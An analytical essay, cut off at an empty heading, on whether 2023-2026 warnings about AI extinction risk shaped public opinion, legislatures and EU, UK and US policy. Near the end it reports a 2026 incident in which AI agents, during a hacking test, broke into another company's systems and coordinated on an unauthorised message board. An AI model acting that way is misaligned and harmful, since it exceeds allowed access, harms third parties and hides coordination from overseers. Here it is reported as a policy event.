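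Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same poll, adds that between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought it almost certainly would. More people saw at least a moderate risk than wanted a pause. This is more likely because many of them hadn't thought about the two answers together than because they accept a moderate risk of extinction in exchange for better technology.

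Bryson Gillette's survey also suggests that opinions are loosely held. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. More than a third must therefore have supported both, even though development can't be slow and paused at the same time. These respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which is closer to what Amodei asked for than to the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition.

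Political scientists distinguish agreement from *salience*, the importance people give to an issue relative to others. A poll question about AI raises the subject whether or not respondents care about it, and they can favour a pause without giving up anything. To measure salience, a pollster might ask which problems matter most without mentioning AI, or find out whether people vote, donate or protest because of it. Suppose that 70% of voters want stricter rules on AI but only 2% would change their vote over it. A legislator who opposes the rules risks losing at most 2% of voters, and a donation from a wealthy opponent of the rules may help the legislator more than those votes would.

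In the June 2025 survey by Trippenbach's foundation, people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, even though about 60% of people in polls expressed concern about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that on issues with low salience, elites and institutions influence policy more than public opinion does. They hope that concern about jobs and children will lead to broad measures, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But they concede that legislators might stop at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

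Political professionals seem to have judged AI's salience similarly, since the super PAC network Leading the Future planned to advertise mainly on other subjects. AI probably became more salient during 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that data centres had become prominent in major political races by October. But a voter angry about a noisy data centre nearby isn't necessarily worried about extinction, and might be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere.

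In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, though respondents did not have to choose between the two. While 67% disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, few thought either major party would handle it better than the other, so even people who cared a great deal about AI had no obvious way to vote on it.

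## Measures of attention in the press, legislatures and policy circles

A statement on AI risk could influence policy even if voters hardly noticed it, by getting editors, officials or legislators to take up a problem they had been ignoring. Political scientists call this *agenda-setting*, which means influencing which problems policymakers attend to rather than what they decide. Researchers looking for this effect have to specify which issue people were attending to. A member of parliament who asks about chatbots in schools is paying attention to AI but not to extinction. One who gives a speech about extinction may have no view on whether the state should license large models.

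### Comparing before and after

The obvious method, counting something such as newspaper articles before and after a statement appears, cannot separate the statement's effect from that of everything else that changed in the same period. Much else happened around the 2023 statements. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter on 22 March. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google made the news in early May, and Sam Altman testified to the US Senate on 16 May. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May.

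Suppose a newspaper ran 40 articles about the dangers of AI in February 2023 and 100 in June, while its total number of articles about AI rose from 400 to 900. If articles about danger had stayed at 10% of the total, there would have been 90 in June. Only the other ten would then be attributable to the statements, Hinton's departure and other alarming news. This correction could understate the effect of the statements, because they may have increased coverage of AI in general.

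Daily article counts are more useful than counts over longer periods. If the count jumps on the day a statement is published, and no company has released a model that week, the statement probably caused the jump, though the extra articles may only report that it was published. Organisers also choose when to publish. GPT-4 had already put AI in the news when the pause letter came out, so public interest may have encouraged the letter, and the letter may also have increased public interest.

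### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues looked at internet searches, which cover a longer period. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the extinction statement, even though they describe it as apparently the most successful attempt so far to draw attention to extreme risks. Searches for the term also stayed extremely low after the pause letter and the British government's AI safety summit of November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press ran many stories about suicides linked to chatbots. The best known was about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI that month.

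The stories about suicide are a plausible cause of the rise, but Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes strict rules on AI, launched in the same month. People who read about it might also have searched for "AI regulation".

A reading "near zero" can also be misleading. Tools such as Google Trends usually set the highest point on a chart to 100 and scale the rest to it. If a later peak is 50 times as high as an earlier one, the earlier peak appears as 2, even if it was a tenfold rise. The choice of search terms also matters, because someone alarmed by the extinction statement might have looked up "Geoffrey Hinton" or "is AI dangerous". The searches are reasonable evidence that warnings of extinction did not lead large numbers of people to look for information about regulation. They provide almost no evidence about ministers' advisers, who are too few to affect the totals.

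Turnout at protests has also been low. About 300 people came to the campaign group PauseAI's largest protest yet, in London in February 2026. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, although signing a petition takes much less effort than marching.

### Whether extinction displaced other concerns

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing harms diverts money and legislators' attention. Late that year, an AI governance analyst who leans towards those worried about extinction checked this claim against search data and grants. Searches for most well-known critics of present harms and their organisations were about as common after the spring's wave of extinction coverage as before it, or more common, while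 interest in extinction itself had fallen back.

The analyst then estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, people and organisations, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Ten of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for the linguist Emily Bender by 0.4 standard deviations and for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 (a standard deviation measures how far a series typically varies from its average). It seemed to reduce searches for "AI ethics" slightly and for "copyright" by 0.3, but most people who search for "copyright" aren't thinking about AI.

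These estimates are valid only if the two kinds of search have no common cause other than general interest in AI. A congressional hearing that covered both extinction and copyright would violate that assumption. The analyst more or less conceded this by calling the evidence weak.

Grant figures also count against a large and rapid diversion of money away from work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures fit Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about extinction did not make readers less worried about immediate harms. However, foundations take months to decide on grants, so any loss of interest might have appeared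 later, and some may have given more because they feared that extinction was getting too much attention.

Diversion of attention is more plausible where time is strictly limited. At the British summit, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers answered that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation.

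### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

American local officials became much more supportive of regulation in this period. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025).

| Officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
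| Government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Two random samples of this size would rarely differ by more than six percentage points by chance, so the 18-point rise in support for regulation is almost certainly real. Its cause is much less clear. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences during the year, and they note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation.

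The extinction statement appeared while the second survey was under way, so a researcher with the date of each reply could compare officials who answered before 30 May with those who answered after it. This would be a sharper test because ChatGPT was equally familiar to both groups. If about half the officials had answered by then, support for regulation would have to differ by roughly eight points between the groups to be statistically significant, so the test could detect only a large effect.

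The officials' other answers suggest that extinction was not their main reason for wanting rules. Across both years, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. Stricter data privacy was the most popular policy, with 80% support, followed by retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs, with 76%. A rule requiring AI systems to be safe, robust and fair had 72% support, but an official could favour it out of concern about biased hiring software. About half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials don't regulate frontier developers, though Hatz and colleagues argue that these officials influence state law.

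### Counting bills and speeches

Legislators' attention to AI also rose steeply. Hatz and colleagues cite counts showing that AI-related bills in Congress increased from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and 14 became law. Many of the state laws concerned particular uses of AI, such as police work, profiling of consumers and faked images in political advertising. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, counted about 1,250 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide in 2022 and nearly 2,200 in 2023.

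All these figures measure attention to AI as a whole. Bills show demand for a specific rule more directly than speeches do, but a bill on faked political advertisements has little to do with a warning about extinction. A better measure would be the share of speeches on AI that mention extinction or loss of control. The US Congress, the UK Parliament and the European Parliament publish dated records of their debates, so researchers can track that share from week to week. They would also have to read the speeches, because a politician may mention a warning to dismiss it.

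### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is a close reading of six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, held between May 2023 and September 2024. Leach sorted passages from 15 hours of recordings into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses expressed and senators then adopted.

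She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point counts ten industry representatives among sixteen. But her own list has 21 witnesses. Nine of them, the largest group but fewer than half, worked for technology companies at the time, including three who ran start-ups that make or detect synthetic media. Another four had present or past ties to the industry. The remaining eight were academics, media executives and a state official.

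Five of the six witnesses at the first two hearings signed the pause letter, the extinction statement or both in 2023. They were Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The sixth witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, signed neither. The signatories' presence doesn't show that they were invited because they signed. Altman testified two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, and a subcommittee studying AI would have wanted to hear from most of these people anyway.

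Leach identifies three beliefs that industry and senators shared: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies' work on it serves the nation's values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman told them that current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". People outside the companies were enthusiastic too. Russell, who had signed the pause letter, estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

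The senators discussed the warnings but altered their subject. At the first hearing, Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. At the second hearing, in July, he brought up the experts' call for a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI development to a gold rush with few law enforcers. The pause letter's demand therefore received attention in the Senate but not support, even from Blumenthal, the chairman, who thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away.

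Two of the six hearings dealt with present harms, one with AI's effect on journalism and the other with faked material in elections, so concern about extinction had not displaced those subjects from the subcommittee's agenda.

Leach attributes the shared beliefs to industry influence, but her method cannot establish where senators got them. American politicians praised innovation and worried about Chinese competition long before Altman testified. Leach illustrates each belief with examples but doesn't count how often it came up or compare the hearings with any others. She describes an industry that wanted light rules. This description fits Montgomery, who asked only for regulation of particular uses, better than it fits Altman, who proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models.

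### How companies reach policymakers

Researchers have also studied influence through interviews. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy what regulatory capture would look like, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
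| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies affect which problems policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby for or against particular measures |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund or employ the researchers whom policymakers consult |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what policymakers can learn about their products |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Policymakers defer to prestigious firms and people |
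| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence what the press reports |

An executive's signature on a public warning could work through several of these channels, by putting a subject on the agenda, attracting the press and drawing on the signatory's prestige. The experts were mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The extinction statement best fits the last of these, since it claimed a high priority for one kind of danger. The first two conflict with the common accusation that AI companies use fear to obtain strict licensing.

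The numbers count the interviews in which each channel came up, so they don't measure how strong the channel is. Agenda-setting may come first because open letters are public, while few outsiders know what a lobbyist told a senator. Seventeen interviews are also too few to rank channels whose counts differ by one or two. And experts who believe that companies set the agenda could be wrong about why the issue rose, as a before-and-after comparison can be, because ChatGPT would have made AI a political subject in 2023 even if no executive had signed anything.

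### Evidence in comments to regulators

Before an American agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish its proposal, invite written comments and consider them. This gives outsiders a more formal way to influence the decision. Critics fear *information capture*, in which well-funded companies submit so much technical material that officials come to depend on it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea on 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, issued by ten federal agencies. Tran's team used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the model's accuracy against hand-labelled documents.

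Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. For comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites. More than half of the 779 organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Civil society groups were the largest category among the 38.

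Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Counting citations can miss some influence, though, because an agency may give extra weight to the opinion of a company that knows how an unreleased model behaves, even if the company cites nothing. The business category also covers firms of every kind, so the results don't describe OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. Tran and colleagues suggest that civil society groups act as "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of source, but a one-sided comment can also cite many kinds of source.

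They also did not measure what regulators did with the comments, since many of the proposals had not yet led to any rule. Earlier research on other subjects is mixed. Some political scientists have found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that agencies that cited a comment made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies may mention comments partly to protect themselves in court.

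### Legislators who sign

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, asks legislators themselves to sign a statement. With a team of three, it persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The signatories include MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the devolved legislatures.

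The campaign provides unusually specific evidence, because each signature records a named legislator's support for a particular kind of rule on grounds of extreme risk. However, the two houses at Westminster have more than 1,400 members, and fewer than one in ten have signed. A backbencher who signs in support of binding regulation in general can also later vote against every bill that proposes it.

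In its request for a law, ControlAI cites the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called the risk of extinction a global priority. This use of the executives' signatures runs against the usual account of regulatory capture. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could not control how campaigners would use their names, and ControlAI has used them to argue for tougher rules than the companies were then seeking.

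The path doesn't prove that the executives' names persuaded anyone. ControlAI's staff met many of the legislators in person, and a good briefing might have worked as well with only the scientists' names. ControlAI could test the effect of its briefings by giving them in random order and comparing how often briefed and waiting legislators mention extreme risks in parliament. To test the effect of the names, it could leave the chief executives out of a random half of the briefings and see whether fewer of those legislators sign.

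## Government responses from 2023 to 2025

Several governments acted on AI within months of the 2023 statements, and their letters, speeches and fact sheets give some of their reasons. Researchers can use these documents for *process tracing*, which tests whether one event caused another by following the documented steps between them. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence by whether passing a given test is necessary for accepting a claim and whether it is sufficient.

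A claim that fails a *hoop test* is almost certainly false, but passing the test supports it only slightly. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a letter prompted a new rule. The probability that the rule came after the letter is 99% if the letter prompted it and 60% if it didn't. Learning that the rule came after the letter raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to 62%, while learning that it came first lowers it to 2%.

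By contrast, passing a *smoking-gun test* changes a researcher's confidence much more than failing it. A researcher might look for a private note in which a minister explains that the letter changed her mind. The chance of finding one might be 20% if the letter mattered and 1% if it didn't. Finding the note would raise the researcher's confidence that the letter mattered from 50% to 95%, but failing to find it would lower it only to 45%.

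| Mark of influence | What its absence suggests | Why its presence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cite the statement | Little, since officials often don't credit outsiders | They may be justifying a decision they had already made |
| The timing fits | The statement did not start the measure | Many other things happened just before |
| The measure matches the request | The statement may only have drawn attention to the subject | Other people may have asked for the same thing |
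| No rival cause is enough by itself | The measure might have come anyway | Researchers may have overlooked a cause |

Collier wrote in 2019 that rival explanations can both be true. ChatGPT and an open letter could therefore both have contributed to the same law. Evidence that a statement influenced a measure is strong if documents show that officials changed the measure because of the statement. It is moderate if officials cited the statement and acted on the same concern but had other reasons that might have been enough. It is weak if little besides timing connects the statement to the measure.

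### The European Union

In April 2023, less than a month after the pause letter, twelve members of the European Parliament answered it in *A Call to Action on Very Powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They included the two members responsible for steering the AI Act through Parliament. They shared some of the letter's concerns and agreed that AI needed "significant political attention", but they disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse the pause. They promised rules in the Act for foundation models, now usually called general-purpose models, and asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a global summit.

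This is direct evidence that the people writing the law had read the letter and taken it seriously. But they gave a different reason for reconsidering their work, the arrival of powerful AI that the public could use. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, likewise reported that members postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April because of systems such as ChatGPT.

The EU had also begun discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT and the pause letter, so neither can have given it the idea. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and national governments were discussing general-purpose AI by the end of that year. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed a joint position that covered general-purpose AI.

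The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These rules took effect in August 2025. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside researchers put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the threshold is close to the level above which the pause letter's signatories wanted to pause training. The Act's preamble also mentions models that copy themselves or escape their developers' control.

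The rules nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct instead. French and German start-ups had lobbied against binding duties. Parliament's negotiators kept binding duties but accepted lighter ones for most models. There is moderate evidence that the pause letter encouraged the negotiators to make a public promise in April 2023, but only weak evidence that it determined what the rules required.

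Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to Parliament on 13 September 2023 and followed it with three proposals (European Commission, 2023, French text). She urged Parliament and national governments to finish the AI Act, which she had proposed two years before the statement. She also offered start-ups the use of European supercomputers. Her newest proposal was a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, which the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported as her main one. The statement may have helped her argue for the panel, but its signatories had not asked for one, and she modelled it on the UN's climate panel.

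Kayser-Bril considers the speech a success for the AI industry and adds that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later. But the Commission proposed its main changes in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. It wanted to delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, while keeping the main duties for general-purpose models. Protection against present harms therefore suffered most, as Kayser-Bril feared. However, the Commission justified the delay by citing the burden on business and the lack of technical standards, which are unrelated to extinction risk.

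### The United Kingdom

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May 2023. According to their joint statement, published by the UK Government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The three men's signatures on the extinction statement became public six days later, so its publication can't have put existential risk on the agenda, though their access to the prime minister may have. Perrigo (2025), in *Ground zero for AI safety*, places the meeting in the aftermath of ChatGPT's release six months earlier.

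Sunak announced on 7 June 2023 that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. On 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he quoted the extinction statement in full. He argued that political leaders had a duty to respond to such dangers because many of the largest companies building AI were warning about them too.

In *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, Blatter lists "confessions" alongside smoking guns as typical evidence for process tracing. Sunak's speech resembles a confession because he gave the developers' warnings as a reason for acting. He could not have made that argument if only academics had signed. But he was speaking in public a week before his own summit and had good reason to quote the most striking warning available. He assured listeners that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk, and his government had published its own analysis that day, including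 an assessment by the intelligence services.

O'Malley (2023), in *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, attributes the summit to Sunak's wish to make Britain a major player in AI and secure his political legacy. This explains his choice of extreme risks as the subject less well than his wish for a summit, since he could have sought the same prestige with one on AI in medicine. Gill, of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, credited him with attempting global leadership but noted complaints about the narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical dangers. At Bletchley Park on 1 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". There is moderate evidence that the developers' warnings helped to determine the summit's subject.

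The evidence of influence is weaker for the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched the next day. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute made an existing taskforce permanent. Ministers had announced the taskforce in April with an initial £100 million, mainly to build Britain's AI capabilities. Its focus shifted towards testing AI for dangers under Ian Hogarth, an investor whom Sunak appointed in June. Hogarth had called for a slower race to "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* that April, so his appointment may have influenced the taskforce more than any petition.

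The institute had no legal power to demand a model or block its release. Sunak refused to "rush to regulate" because he did not see how to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood. Executives from seven companies praised the institute, including Nick Clegg of Meta, which had generally played down extreme risks. Supporting voluntary tests committed them to very little, so their praise is poor evidence that they feared such risks.

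### The United States

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House on 4 May 2023. The White House (2023) lists three subjects for the meeting: openness about AI systems, ways to test them and protection against attack. It describes the meeting as part of work that already included its October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and doesn't mention the pause letter, which none of the four executives had signed. Biden joined them briefly and, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*, asked them to "educate us as to what you think is most needed to protect society".

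Twelve days later, Altman made the most specific request of any frontier developer's leader that year. Crowell & Moring's *Overview of the First U.S. Senate Hearing on the Oversight of A.I.* records that he proposed a licensing agency, a list of safety standards and independent audits. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported creating a federal agency. But Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and despite the bipartisan support, Congress never created the agency.

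On 21 July seven companies accepted eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Several of the commitments closely resemble practices that Altman had described in May.

| Commitment in July | What OpenAI already did, according to Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* |
|---|---|
| Test models before release, partly with independent experts | It had tested GPT-4 for more than six months and invited outside experts to look for faults |
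| Protect the weights of unreleased models | It kept the weights of its best models within OpenAI and Microsoft and had controls against insider theft |
| Help outsiders to find and report security flaws | It had begun paying researchers who reported them |

The overlap could mean that the companies shaped the commitments, or that officials chose existing practices because they wanted something they could obtain quickly. Either way, the chief executives' meetings with officials are a more plausible source of the commitments than their signatures. The commitment to develop watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, went further than the practices Altman had described. It also matched a request in the pause letter, though worries about fake images were already widespread.

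Officials were drafting an executive order by July 2023, and Biden signed it on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had passed that threshold at the time. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered models that could escape human control through deception, a fear similar to those behind both 2023 statements.

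Biden had other reasons to act. According to Fortune (2023), his scientific advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, recalled that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing AI-generated images of himself and his dog. Reed also mentioned the film *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, in an interview quoted in another Fortune (2023) report. Landers and Barr (2023) report that Obama also helped Biden draft the AI executive order.

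The reporting rules may have come from specialists. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that researchers at RAND, a think tank that advises the US government, had played a key role in preparing the order. RAND's head had warned Congress about catastrophic risks from AI, and RAND had received millions of dollars from a foundation concerned about those risks. People who shared the signatories' fears therefore probably influenced the order, but there is only weak evidence that the 2023 statements did.

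### The pause that nobody took

No government imposed the six-month pause that the open letter called for, and no frontier developer adopted it. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* reports that American policymakers were silent in the first week. When a reporter asked about the letter, the White House press secretary said the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed many of the letter's concerns. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution argued that governments needed to improve existing efforts rather than start again.

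Two events that spring resembled a pause, but neither was clearly a response to the letter. On 31 March, nine days after the letter appeared, Italy's data protection authority announced a temporary ban on ChatGPT. It acted under privacy law, after users' data leaked on 20 March, before the letter was published. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He presented this as a correction to an earlier draft of the letter, not as a concession to it. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini.

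The signatories had made other requests, and governments met some of them at least in part.

| Request in the pause letter | EU AI Act | US executive order | UK in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New authority for AI | An AI Office supervises general-purpose models | A safety institute with no power to license | A safety institute with no legal powers |
| Tracking of powerful models and computing power | Developers report models above 10²⁵ operations | Companies report larger training runs and big computing clusters | No requirement |
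| Watermarking | Developers must mark AI-generated content | Guidance only | No requirement |
| Audits | Developers test their riskiest models | Developers report their own test results | The institute tests models if companies agree |
| Liability for harm | Left to a separate proposal | None | None |

Government measures matched the letter most closely on tracking computing power, a more unusual idea than watermarking. However, researchers had proposed it before the letter, so officials could have taken it directly from them.

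In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting "the global conversation about AI risk". It listed later developments, including the EU's stronger draft law, congressional hearings and emergency White House meetings. The letter's part in the European debate is documented, but the organisers' only evidence linking it to the White House meetings was timing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, recalled supporting the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. The letter achieved those aims, but Gary Marcus, a signatory, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", because no new laws had passed.

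Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* concluded that the organisers had lost the argument for a pause but had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, now put his hopes in the British summit and called the voluntary commitments "not nearly up to the task". The investor Reid Hoffman thought the letter had damaged its organisers' credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they would need.

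The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, nine days before the first anniversary of the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Marcus's complaint about the lack of laws was therefore out of date by the anniversary. The institute marked the occasion by again crediting the letter with starting a global debate, a much smaller achievement than the halt it had requested.

### From safety to competitiveness

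By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign in Washington against strict AI rules. Its members included Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would let China overtake America in AI.

Some legislators became less alarmed that year. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had said in January 2023 that he was "freaked out" by AI, now wanted to know exactly what threat a law would prevent. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House task force on AI, called licences for frontier models "the wrong path".

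The same tests apply to the campaign as to the open letters. The evidence that it influenced legislators is moderate, since its timing fits and they repeated its arguments. But Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and could have reached his view without IBM. Lieu may have become harder to persuade because a year had passed without a catastrophe.

Opponents also attacked the people carrying out Biden's order. In April 2024 his administration appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety at its new safety institute. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) presented this as part of an infiltration by followers of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. The article claimed that Christiano saw a "50/50" chance of human extinction.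 But in an April 2023 post, he had put the chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in any way at 46%. By the time the article appeared, the warnings about AI had become a reason for some conservatives to oppose the order.

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he made American global dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the day Trump revoked the order, and it alarmed American investors the following week. R1 strengthened the argument for competing with China, but it doesn't explain the repeal, which Republicans had promised six months earlier.

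At the Paris summit in February 2025, a successor to the Bletchley summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work but kept studying cyberattacks and biological weapons. The United States also kept its institute but removed "safety" from the name. Testing models for threats to national security was easier to defend than regulating their developers, and the British government still had not introduced the law on powerful models that it had promised in 2024.

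In Europe, von der Leyen had prepared for the change in the speech in which she quoted the extinction statement. She announced that she had asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, to write a report on competitiveness, and promised to cut companies' reporting duties by a quarter. Draghi criticised the burden of EU technology rules in September 2024. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI.

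Some governments changed course even though neither the scientists nor the chief executives had retracted their 2023 warnings. The warnings were therefore not enough to sustain a policy once other politicians took office or priorities changed. Some signatories had also changed what they asked for. Altman had proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition in October 2025, but no government adopted it.

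## Government responses in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the break-in is a strong alternative to the pacing petition and Amodei's essays as an explanation for what governments did in the second half of that year. Politicians could have reacted to it without reading anything an executive had signed.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. The pacing petition appeared a week later. In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and coordinated it on an unauthorised message board.

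The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei acknowledged in September. But it gave politicians a documented case of AI systems leaving a test and breaking into another company's computers. According to HeadTopics' *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, the attack alarmed lawmakers and led to more calls for regulation. By 11 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Amodei published his first pacing essay the next day, so it can't have prompted the inquiry.

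The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed the investigation. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. If so, neither the disclosure nor the petition can have prompted it, though either could have changed its scope.

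The companies' demands predated the breach. According to Axios, Amodei had asked for mandatory testing in June, when he wrote that an executive order by Donald Trump should go further. The petition's organisers had probably also started work before OpenAI's admission, since gathering more than a thousand signatures from competing companies in a week would be hard. But the breach made these demands more urgent, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The essay and the breach may therefore each have led some politicians to take the other more seriously.

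The content of a measure can help show whether it was a response to the breach or to the petition and essays. The breach was a failure to keep AI agents inside a test, while the petition was about AI systems speeding up AI research. A rule against models entering other people's computers therefore suggests a response to the breach. The breach alone gives little reason to slow the use of AI to build better AI, so a rule that does this suggests a response to the petition or the essays.

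### Trump's first answer

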